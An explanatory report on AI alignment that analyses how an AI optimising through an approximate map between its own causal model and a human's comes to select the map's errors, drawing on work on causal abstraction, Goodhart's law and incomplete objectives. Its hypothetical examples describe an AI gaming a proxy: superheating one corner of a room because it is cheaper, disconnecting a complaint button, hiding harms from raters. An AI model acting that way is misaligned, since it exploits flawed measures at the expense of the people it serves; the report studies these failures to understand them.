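# Optimization pressure toward regions where a human-AI causal abstraction fails

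## What is a causal abstraction between a human's model and an AI's?

A causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse causal model of the same system, in which the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of actions. For example, a litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, but an engineer can reason about its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. This works because heating the gas changes its temperature and pressure just as the combined motions of the molecules imply.

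The same relation arises between a person's model and an AI's in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. People value comfort, health and fairness, which are variables in a human model of the world. An AI may use a much finer model that lacks these variables. It can then pursue human values only through a map from its own states and actions to those in the human model, and in practice that map is approximate.

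An approximate map can work well for the actions people usually take and badly for others. An AI that searches a large set of actions for the one that scores best under the map may choose one that people rarely take. This worry is related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. It raises the questions of whether this search favours actions for which the map is wrong, and whether any limit on the map's error rules out serious loss. Few authors have framed these questions in terms of causal models, so answering them requires combining results about abstraction with results about optimisation.

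### Causal models, contexts and interventions

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses structural causal models, a standard formal tool for reasoning about cause and effect. Such a model has exogenous variables, which represent outside factors that the model doesn't explain, and endogenous variables, each with a structural equation that gives its value in terms of the other variables. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. The paper considers only acyclic models, in which no variable depends on itself through others, so given a context, one can solve the equations one at a time and find the value of every variable.

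A person's model of a heated room might have one exogenous variable, the weather, and two endogenous variables, the temperature of the room and the comfort of the person sitting in it. One equation gives the temperature as a function of the weather, and another gives comfort as a function of the temperature.

An intervention sets one or more endogenous variables to chosen values by replacing each variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting the room to 21 degrees removes the temperature's dependence on the weather but keeps the equation for comfort, and the solution of the altered model is the predicted effect. Intervening differs from observing, because someone can learn a little about the weather outside from a thermometer that reads 21 in an unheated room, but not after setting the heating to 21. A causal model also includes a set of allowed interventions,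 the ones that are feasible or that the modeller cares about. L(u, i) denotes the state of model L that results from intervention i in context u.

The AI's model of the same room is finer. Suppose it divides the air into 20 equal cells, each with its own temperature, and tracks the occupant's bodily state. Present-day AI systems learn whatever model they have in training, and nobody writes such equations into them, so the assumption that they have one needs support. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, across a large enough set of changes in its environment, must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem, but with an exception for optimal agents that care only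 about the immediate result of their next action, which need not learn how actions move the world from one state to the next. The assumption is therefore safe for capable, adaptable agents that plan ahead, but may fail for narrow ones. A real AI's model would also contain mistakes, but treating it as accurate simplifies matters, because all the error then lies between it and the human's model.

Much of the literature uses the same mathematics to interpret neural networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network itself as the detailed model and ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes its computation. For questions about human values, the detailed model is instead the AI's model of the outside world.

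### The state map and the intervention map

The AI's model is the low-level model, and the person's is the high-level model. The state map, τ (tau), assigns a high-level state to every low-level state. In the room example, τ averages the 20 cell temperatures to get the room's temperature and converts the occupant's bodily state into a degree of comfort. Many low-level states map to the same high-level state, and at least one low-level state must map to each high-level state.

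Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with earlier work on the climate of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at a grid of locations. The high-level model has one wind variable and one temperature variable, each with only a few values. One of the temperature values that the researchers' method learned turned out to match El Niño.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any map that groups low-level variables into high-level ones decomposes into three operations: dropping variables, bundling several variables into one, and treating several values of a variable as the same value. Averaging the room's temperature uses the last two. It bundles the 20 cell temperatures into a single list, then treats all lists with the same mean as equal. The second step discards the information about where the heat is.

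The intervention map, ω (omega), maps low-level interventions to high-level ones, as τ does for states. The formal comparison of causal models across levels goes back to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, who accepted any ω that made the two models agree, within a mild ordering condition. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that a convenient choice of ω can hide important differences, and they derived ω from τ instead. For each low-level intervention, they apply τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the results are exactly the states compatible with some high-level intervention, ω assigns that intervention; otherwise ω is undefined for the low-level intervention. For example, fixing all 20 cells at 21 degrees is compatible with any bodily state of the occupant. Applying τ therefore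 gives all the high-level states in which the room is at 21 degrees, so ω assigns "set the room to 21 degrees".

Some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern describe a vote among 99 people in three groups of 33, where the high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. If one member of the first group is forced to vote in favour, that group's total can still be anywhere from 1 to 33, and no intervention on the totals has the same effect.

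Many low-level interventions can also implement the same high-level intervention. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, one can stop a light bulb from emitting light by flipping the switch or removing the bulb. In the room, there are far more options, because every pattern of cell temperatures with a mean of 21 implements the same instruction.

### Exact abstraction

With both maps in hand, there are two routes from a low-level action to a high-level result. One can perform the action in the low-level model, work out the consequences and translate the final state with τ. Or one can translate the action with ω before anything happens and predict the result in the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the low-level model L when the two routes always end in the same high-level state, that is, when for every allowed low-level intervention i and every context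 u

τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i)),

where u′ is the high-level context that corresponds to u.

Rubenstein and colleagues use the gas to illustrate the benefit. An engineer could work out the effect of heating by altering the motion of every particle and then computing the resulting temperature and pressure. If the equation holds, a model with only temperature and pressure gives the same answer.

The condition's most important consequence is that two low-level actions implementing the same high-level intervention must have the same results after translation, in every context. This follows because the right-hand side depends on the low-level action only through ω(i). *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) states a closely related requirement, the abstract invariance condition, under which two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they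 have the same downstream effects.

Total cholesterol violates this condition because it is the sum of LDL, which increases the rate of heart disease, and HDL, which decreases it. A diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on the heart. Rubenstein and colleagues trace a history of contradictory trials to this ambiguity. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, and others found that it raised the risk. In a numerical example from Xia and Bareinboim, an analyst sorts three insurance plans into cheap and expensive. A claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one of the two cheap plans and 0.1 under the other, so a cheap plan has no single effect on a claim. Xia and Bareinboim observe that people generally take the condition for granted when they abstract, although it is hard to verify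 without the true model, and that any compression of the data breaks it if the lost information matters further down the causal chain.

### Approximate abstraction

Beckers and colleagues hold that high-level models in science are, in general, only approximate abstractions. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases and extremely useful all the same. Their simplest definition, numbered 3.2, keeps the two routes and measures how far apart they end. It needs a distance between high-level states, such as the difference in comfort. For one intervention in one context, the consistency error is

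e(u, i) = distance between τ(L(u, i)) and H(u′, ω(i)).

The worst-case error is the largest value of e(u, i) over all allowed interventions and all contexts. One freedom remains, the matching of low-level contexts u to high-level contexts u′, and the definition uses whichever matching makes the worst case smallest:

d(L, H) = min over matchings of ( max over u and i of e(u, i) ).

If d(L, H) is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

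Much depends on which interventions the definition allows and how it measures distance. The maximum runs only over allowed interventions, so an action outside that set can have any effect without changing d. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because it reflects somebody's interests. A researcher who does not care about height can give it a weight of zero, and wrong predictions about height then add nothing to the distance. Similarly, if the distance left out something people value, a model would count as accurate even where its predictions about that thing were badly wrong.

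The error can have two sources. First, the high-level equations may be slightly off. Beckers and colleagues show that replacing the equations of an exact abstraction with others whose predictions stay within α of the originals gives an approximate abstraction with error at most α. Better equations remove this kind of error. Second, the map may merge implementations that have different effects, as the cholesterol total does. Better equations can reduce this error but can't eliminate it. If two implementations of one intervention lead, in the same context, to high-level states a distance D apart, the high-level model makes a single prediction for both. By the triangle inequality, that prediction is at least D/2 away from one of them.

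Researchers disagree about whether a causal abstraction should allow for error from the start. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) treats approximation as inherent in any abstraction learned from data. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which concerns supervising AI systems more powerful than today's, assumes an exact linear translation from an AI's features to a human's because the AI is very capable. Capability does make a faithful translation of states more plausible, but it doesn't remove the obstacle that Xia and Bareinboim describe. Even an AI that understands perfectly what a doctor means by total cholesterol is left with a concept that combines opposite effects.

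There is also no agreement on how to score an abstraction. Some authors average over interventions instead of taking the maximum as in Definition 3.2, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) finds no consensus on which of the many related notions suits which situation. There is better evidence that a score should involve interventions of some kind. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than thirty candidate measures on ten systems, each with a known correct high-level explanation and deliberately broken ones. Only causal measures reliably separated valid from invalid explanations, and only when they also tested the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out. A known weakness of measures that compare a model with passive observations is that different mechanisms can produce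 the same observations but respond differently to interventions.

### Why human values have to pass through the map

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) explains why stating the AI's goal in low-level terms, without the human model, fails. He starts from two facts about human values that are hard to reconcile.

People care about the actual state of the world, not just their estimate of it. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The AI may infer that people object to mass killing only when it reaches the news, and an AI that maximised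 the person's rankings would keep such killing out of sight.

People care about variables in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars, and the happiness of others, including others they will never meet. Wentworth calls these latent variables, meaning that people infer them rather than observe them directly. People don't care about the positions of molecules for their own sake, and they had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

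An AI trying to help a human could plan with the human's model, but it would then inherit that model's mistakes about how the world works. If it uses its own model instead, the quantities that human values depend on may not be defined there. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the variables in the human's model, if any do. A state map is a proposed answer that lets the AI predict outcomes with its own low-level model and evaluate them in the high-level terms of the human's model.

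Wentworth's hard cases correspond closely to the conditions on the two maps. Someone may value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, no low-level state corresponds to "the ghosts are happy", which violates the requirement that every high-level state have a corresponding low-level state. The concept of a tree is much less problematic because it picks out a pattern that recurs across the Earth and that even an alien would find useful for prediction. Genetic engineering would have had no place in a premodern thinker's world model, much as a single forced vote has no place in a model of group totals, and ω is undefined for such an action. A state map that inferred happiness from smiles would overvalue an outcome in which the smile is really a grimace. The translation error is the difference between the value the map assigns to an outcome and the outcome's actual value. It is distinct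 from the consistency error, which compares two predictions of the high-level state and takes τ as given.

Wentworth develops the argument for an idealised human, a perfect reasoner who maximises expected utility over a causal model. Real people are nothing like that, but the core of the argument depends only on two assumptions, that people's values refer to coarse concepts and that what happens matters more than what people believe has happened.

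### A room at 21 degrees

Beckers and colleagues give the example of someone who sets a room to 70°F, about 21°C. That person does not normally consider that the room could reach that average with one corner superheated and the rest frozen. If the room is divided into 20 equal cells, for instance, 19 cells at −5°C and one at 515°C have a mean of exactly 21°C. Beckers and colleagues add that people often know something about the mechanism, such as that a heater with a fan most likely spreads the warmth evenly.

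Suppose an AI can choose among 100 implementations of "set the room to 21 degrees". The human's model includes the room's temperature but not where the heat is, so it predicts a comfort of 10 for every implementation. The low-level model gives the comfort each one actually produces. Each also has a running cost, measured on the same scale as comfort. The numbers are illustrative.

| Implementation | How many | Mean temperature | Comfort predicted by the human model | Actual comfort | Cost |
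|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even heat | 99 | 21 °C | 10 | 9.9 | 5 |
| One corner superheated, the rest frozen | 1 | 21 °C | 10 | 0 | 3 |

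## How does maximising through the map select for its errors?

An AI whose task is to keep the room's occupant comfortable can use the state map and the intervention map either to plan in the human's model or to plan in its own model and translate the results. The two methods rely on different parts of the map, so they go wrong in different circumstances.

### Planning in the human's model or in the AI's own

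To plan in the human's model, the AI searches the high-level interventions for the one with the best predicted result, perhaps "set the room to 21 degrees". Only then does it look for a low-level action that implements it. If w is the value that the person places on each high-level state, a low-level action i gets the score

w(H(u′, ω(i))).

This score does not use the low-level model L. If the room ends up in a different high-level state from the one the human's model predicted, the mismatch is consistency error.

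To plan in its own model, the AI works out what each low-level action would do, applies τ to the final state and scores the result:

w(τ(L(u, i))).

Mistakes in the human's equations now do no harm, because the AI doesn't use them. It predicts that a frozen room with one superheated corner will leave the occupant miserable, and rejects that plan. But it relies completely on τ, so it is vulnerable to translation errors.

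Suppose that τ estimates comfort from complaints, because people who are cold usually complain. An occupant who has passed out from cold makes no complaint, so τ assigns the outcome a comfort score of 10. The AI may correctly predict the loss of consciousness, and the occupant's body temperature to a tenth of a degree, but these predictions don't affect the score because τ discards everything except whether the occupant complains.

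Let V(i) be the true value of what action i brings about. When the AI plans in the human's model, the error in its score has two parts:

w(H(u′, ω(i))) − V(i) = [ w(H(u′, ω(i))) − w(τ(L(u, i))) ] + [ w(τ(L(u, i))) − V(i) ].

The left-hand bracket is the consistency error, expressed as value. If w changes by at most k for each unit of distance between high-level states, this bracket is at most k × e(u, i). The right-hand bracket is the translation error. Planning in the human's model is subject to both errors, although they may partly cancel, while planning in an accurate low-level model is subject only to the translation error.

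This seems to favour the AI's own model, but people can more easily follow and object to a plan made in human terms than one about 20 cell temperatures and a bloodstream. Wentworth described this dilemma in *The Pointers Problem*. In a follow-up, Abram Demski imagines people who can think of depression only as a single hidden condition, and an AI that instead models a cluster of symptoms reinforcing one another. The AI treats depression poorly if it adopts the human model. But its own model has no variable for depression, so if it works from that, it may end up trying to convince people that depression has gone. This would amount to using a state map that infers depression from people's beliefs about it.

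### The regret inequality

Whichever way the AI uses the map, it maximises a proxy score P(i) that equals true value plus error:

P(i) = V(i) + E(i).

A positive E(i) means that the AI overestimates the action. Let i* be the action with the highest true value and î the action with the highest proxy score. Since the AI preferred î,

V(î) + E(î) ≥ V(i*) + E(i*).

Moving the terms around gives

V(i*) − V(î) ≤ E(î) − E(i*).

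The left-hand side is the regret, the value the AI gave up by not taking the best action. The right-hand side is the error at the chosen action minus the error at the best one. The result follows from elementary algebra, without relying on any properties of causal models, and holds for any set of actions and any pattern of errors. It assumes that the AI finds the exact maximum, which real agents do only roughly.

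An error that is the same for every action cancels out. If τ adds 5 to the comfort of every outcome, all the AI's scores are wrong, but it still chooses the best action. The AI loses value only when it overestimates the chosen action more than the best one, and the difference must be at least as large as the loss. To lose 8 units of value, for example, it must overestimate the chosen action by at least 8 more than the best one.

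The inequality gives an upper bound on the regret. The actual regret is below this bound by the chosen action's lead in proxy score, P(î) − P(i*). When î and i* have the same proxy score, the regret equals the difference in their errors.

### Value plus error

The LessWrong article *Goodhart's Curse* argues that a powerful agent optimising a proxy for human values will "implicitly seek out upward divergences" of the proxy from those values. The inequality supports a version of this, because regret is never negative and so the chosen action's error is never smaller than the best action's. But the AI maximises the sum of value and error, so it doesn't necessarily choose the action where the map is most wrong, because that action's value may be too low for the error to make up the difference.

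The action with the largest error beats a better action only if the difference in their errors is larger than the difference in their true values. In the example of the unconscious occupant, suppose that heating the room evenly produces a true comfort of 9.9, which τ scores correctly, and letting it freeze produces a true comfort of 0. If τ gives a silent, unconscious person a comfort of 10, the AI lets the room freeze, because 10 is more than 9.9. If τ also takes posture into account and gives a comfort of 6, the AI heats the room, even though the frozen room still has the largest error, at 6. An AI will be drawn to the largest errors in general only if errors vary more from action to action than true values do.

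A simple statistical case makes this precise. Let true values and errors vary independently across actions, each with a normal distribution centred on zero. Among actions with a given proxy score, the average share of the score that is error is

variance of errors ÷ (variance of values + variance of errors).

If values have three times the standard deviation of errors, a tenth of a high score is error, rising to nine tenths if the ratio is reversed. Other distributions can behave very differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends critically on the tail of the error, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

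Decision analysts call a related effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect the option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. The chooser's regret is still zero, because no other option was better.

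As the true values move apart, errors change the choice less often and the expected disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler's original figures understated the disappointment and made it shrink too quickly, so they published new ones in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With a gap of 1 between neighbouring true values, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original 0.22. With a gap of 3, the chooser finds it 98% of the time and the disappointment falls to 0.07. We can also check the regret inequality against the figures for a gap of 1. A wrong choice happens 27% of the time and gives up at least 1 in true value, so the expected regret is at least 0.27. The inequality limits it to at most 0.54, because the best option's own error averages zero.

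### Choosing among implementations

Once an AI that plans in the human's model has settled on "set the room to 21 degrees", it still has to choose how to do it. Every implementation has the same predicted comfort, so the AI must choose on some other basis, such as cost, speed or a side goal. With the costs given earlier for the room, the net scores are as follows.

| Implementation | Predicted net score | True net value | Error |
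|---|---|---|---|
| Even heat | 10 − 5 = 5 | 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 | 0.1 |
| One corner superheated, the rest frozen | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 |

The AI superheats the corner. Its regret is 4.9 − (−3) = 7.9. The error for superheating the corner exceeds the error for heating evenly by 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, which is 2 more than the regret because the corner option led by 7 − 5 = 2 in predicted score. An AI that planned in its own model, with a τ that mapped the occupant's bodily state correctly, would have scored the options at 4.9 and −3 and heated the room evenly.

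The AI picks the superheated corner because it costs less, and the human model's mistake about comfort only removes the reason to avoid it. If the corner had cost 6, the AI would have chosen even heat, despite the same error of 10. But a saving of just 0.01 would have been enough for the AI to choose the corner, and the regret would then have been 9.89.

The risk therefore depends on whether the implementations that use the fewest resources tend to be the harmful ones. There is some reason to expect this, because ordinary methods often use resources for things that the human's model doesn't mention. For example, a heater may run a fan to spread the warmth, and an AI that minimises electricity use would drop the fan. Beckers and colleagues propose assigning a probability to each implementation of a high-level intervention, to record what people know about such mechanisms. But those probabilities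 describe the heaters that people use, and they can stop being accurate when an AI designs its own way of heating the room.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) makes the more general claim that a system optimising an objective will often push variables the objective leaves out to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions how often this happens. It is likely when the variables in the objective must reach unusual values, but less clear when they need only plausible ones. A mean of 21 degrees is plausible and can be reached without freezing a room. In the example, the cost creates the pressure toward the extreme.

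A side goal can be more arbitrary than thrift. In a discussion below Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim imagines a person who asks an AI for a glass of water without knowing that heavy water exists. The AI knows of two kinds of water and supplies equal amounts of each, and the harm takes months to appear. The structure of the example is sound, although a single glass of heavy water would do little damage in reality. The AI has the better causal model, and the instruction is clear in the person's model, but the person can't rule out heavy water without having a concept of it.

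### Total cholesterol

In an example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, HDL and LDL cholesterol can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. In their invented numbers, a person with high HDL and low LDL has a 10% chance of heart disease, while someone with low HDL and high LDL has an 80% chance. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lead to either risk, depending on which type the drug leaves high.

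Suppose a doctor models heart disease using only total cholesterol and fits the model to the general population. Spirtes and Scheines's figures imply heart disease rates of 40% at low total cholesterol, 61% at medium and 30% at high. If a guideline fixes the target at medium, an AI that plans with this model predicts a 61% risk for both the drug that raises HDL and the one that raises LDL, so it buys the cheaper one. If that is the drug that raises LDL, the patient's risk is 80% instead of 10%.

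If the AI can also choose the target, it aims for high total cholesterol, with a predicted risk of 30%. Only one combination produces that level, so the prediction is exactly right, and a check on the chosen plan's accuracy would find no error. But the AI misses the best option, high HDL with low LDL, which carries a 10% risk but belongs to the medium category. The AI loses 20 percentage points without overestimating its chosen action. It underestimates the best action by 51 points, which also satisfies the inequality.

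Spirtes and Scheines list several honest answers to the question of what medium total cholesterol does to the heart: the whole range of effects, an average over the implementations with stated probabilities, or "can't tell". They call it misleading to give one number without indicating that others are possible, and they point out that a randomised trial would do exactly that. The trial's data would not show that the result depended on how the doctors had changed the patients' cholesterol.

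Not every coarse variable has this defect. In a second version of the example, medium total cholesterol gives a 30% risk of heart disease whichever type is high, so the choice of drug doesn't affect that risk. It does affect the risk of another disease, which is 20% with low HDL and 90% with high HDL. A map can thus be safe for one outcome people value and unsafe for another. The harmless case also requires two probabilities to match exactly, a coincidence ruled out by faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference. When the effects do differ, redrawing the human's model may not help. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) finds that a graph in which total cholesterol causes heart disease is invalid, as is one with the arrow reversed, and suggests that perhaps no causal graph of the two variables is adequate.

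### Goodhart's law and the map

Charles Goodhart originally remarked, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the term "Goodhart's law" now covers, each corresponding to a different way a map between models can fail. The four mechanisms often occur together.

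Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random error, so that selecting for a high proxy also selects for high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. For the map, this corresponds to small errors scattered over many actions, which is the case the variance formula describes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to correct the estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend the same correction. It makes expectations more realistic but doesn't always improve the choice, because shrinking every score toward the average by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if the AI knows that some scores are less reliable than others, such as those of implementations nobody has tried,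 and shrinks them more.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the world out of the region in which people observed the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the relationship may then fail. The human's model may have been a simplification that was accurate only within the usual range, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. For example, the claim that comfort depends on mean temperature works well only in rooms with roughly even heat. Or the process may change beyond some threshold, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Similarly, an occupant's silence is a fair sign of comfort but abruptly stops being one if the occupant loses consciousness. Such sharp changes make extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, as *Embedded Agency* observes, because data from ordinary conditions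 give no sign of them.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. Two quantities can rise and fall together because they share a cause, in which case pushing one up doesn't raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. In the simplest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, as a teacher does by changing a grade. An AI that disconnected the occupant's complaint button would be doing this to τ.

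This variant is the closest to a failure of causal abstraction, because causal abstraction concerns the effects of actions. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* applies the same reasoning to the metrics used to train AI systems. Even if a metric correlates with the goal, improving the metric may not keep improving the goal. Manheim thinks caution helps less against causal mistakes than against regressional and extremal ones, because an AI that tries to limit its side effects has to predict them with the same faulty causal model. This worry is most serious for an AI that plans using the human's model. An AI with an accurate model of its own would foresee the side effects, though τ might still give them no weight.

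Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with a different goal. For example, suppose a landlord pays a contractor for every room that averages 21 degrees. The contractor wants to save money, so they look for the cheapest way to reach that average, whatever it does to the tenants. An AI that only maximises the proxy score isn't an adversary in this sense, because it has no other goal. An AI with a side goal is in the contractor's position. It can choose whichever implementation serves that goal, and the result will score as highly as any other under the human's model.

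### Variables that the map leaves out

A state map can omit a variable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when people value L attributes of the world but the AI's objective includes only J < L of them. The AI acts directly on the true state of the world and makes no prediction errors, so the whole problem is what this report calls translation error.

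The model assumes that more of any attribute is always better for the human, and that each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor. It also assumes that all the attributes draw on shared resources, so at the limit of what is feasible the AI can raise one only by lowering another. Finally, it assumes that the objective stays fixed while the AI changes the world step by step, raising its score toward the highest achievable value.

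Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Otherwise, the AI could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and get a better score.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each starts at 5, for a total of 20. None can fall below zero, and their squares can sum to at most 100. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system does best by raising both to about 7.1 and reducing diversity and well-being to zero. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

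The loss in this version is limited because the floor is zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, however low, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push the human below it, provided that the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every utility level, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further gain in revenue is then worth less compared with what it displaces.

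Under the theorem's conditions, optimisation favours error much more strongly than in the general case, where an action's error may be unrelated to how the AI earns its score. Here the AI raises its score by taking resources from the omitted attributes, which also widens the gap between the score and the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI could hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in a suitably chosen proxy would be an equal gain in true utility. Omitting a variable does damage only if the AI can raise its score by changing it. The human's model of the room could omit the colour of the walls without harm, because repainting them wouldn't make heating any cheaper.

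Other results reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which found that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the true one. This result is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem because it shows only that this outcome is possible, not that it is inevitable.

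Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an objective must tell a highly capable AI about human values for the AI to be safe. They define catastrophe as a value below some threshold, T. The threshold lies between what an AI achieves by acting without any knowledge and the much worse result of competently maximising an arbitrary goal. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

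(1/p) × D(T, b)

bits of information about the true values. Here b is a number slightly above the average true value that an AI achieves by maximising the best goal chosen without any information about human values. D(T, b) measures how far apart T and b are when one treats both as probabilities. The remaining term, p, is the chance that a capable AI can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the easiest outcome. It matters because a safe outcome is of no use if the AI can't reach it, so the objective has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes to be confident of a reachable one.

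The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. Human values aren't independent in this way, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups, with equal values inside each group and independent values across groups. Such a grouping is a state map that never merges outcomes of different value. The same formula holds, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If the groups are as broad as "the occupant is comfortable", a capable AI can almost always reach one, and the formula may require only a few bits.

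Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to stay enormous even so, because they think similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that an objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But with T at 0.5, b at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, far less than the data developers already use to train AI systems. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are far rarer than this, or far harder to reach.

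## What does a small average error guarantee?

By the regret inequality, an AI's loss depends on the map's error at the action the AI chooses. An average error measures how wrong the map is, on average, for actions drawn at random from a stated distribution. A small average therefore limits the loss only if the AI's choice resembles a random draw from that distribution, or if large errors are so rare that even an intensive search seldom finds one.

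### From the worst case to the average

The worst-case measure, Definition 3.2, takes the largest consistency error over all contexts and all allowed interventions. Beckers and colleagues relax it in stages. Their Definition 4.4 averages the error over contexts, weighted by probability, but keeps the maximum over low-level interventions. An error that occurs only during a freak storm now counts in proportion to the storm's probability, but an error caused by superheating one corner of the room still counts in full. Their Definition 4.8 also averages over the low-level interventions that implement each high-level one, again weighted by probability, and takes the maximum only over high-level interventions such as "set the room to 21 degrees".

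*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) replaces the last remaining maximum with an average. The paper builds surrogates, substitutes that take less computation to run, for simulations that track every individual in an economy or an epidemic. Its abstraction error is the average discrepancy between the surrogate's predicted distribution of outcomes and the translated outcomes of the full simulation, over low-level interventions drawn from a fixed distribution.

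| Measure | Contexts | Implementations | High-level interventions | Error for the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition 3.2 | worst | worst | worst | 10 |
| Definition 4.4 | average | worst | worst | 10 |
| Definition 4.8 | average | average | worst | 0.199 |
| Average over every intervention | average | average | average | 0.0199 |

The last column averages over the room's 100 implementations, with each equally likely. With an error of 0.1 for even heat and 10 for the superheated corner, the average is (99 × 0.1 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.199. The bottom row averages over ten temperatures that people are equally likely to ask for, assuming that the map is exact for the other nine. The same map therefore has an error of 10 or about 0.02, depending on the definition.

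Beckers and colleagues also define a variant for people who mind serious mistakes but not small ones. It replaces the average error with the probability of an error of at least some size β. For the room, that probability is 1% when β is 5.

There are good reasons to average. Beckers and colleagues point out that abstractions are often meant to exclude rare boundary cases, as when people apply the ideal gas law only to gases in equilibrium. People also often can't observe the low-level implementation, but they know that some states are rare, such as half a room freezing when the heater has a fan. Dyer and colleagues add that policymakers prefer some interventions to others, for reasons such as cost, and a surrogate should be most accurate for the ones they are likely to use.

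### When an AI picks the implementation

All of these reasons depend on the implementation being drawn from the distribution used to compute the average error. Suppose the fan cuts the chance of a superheated corner from one in a hundred to one in a million. The average error falls from 0.199 to about 0.1. An AI that looks for the cheapest implementation still finds the corner, and the error there is still 10.

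Dyer and colleagues warn that the average error can be low even when the error for a particular intervention is large. They also use Markov's inequality to prove that the chance of a randomly drawn intervention having an error of at least x is no more than the average error divided by x. In the room, at most 0.199 ÷ 10, or about 2%, of the implementations can have an error of 10, and in fact 1% do. This limit is useful to someone who draws interventions at random, but it gives no protection against an AI that needs to find only one with a large error.

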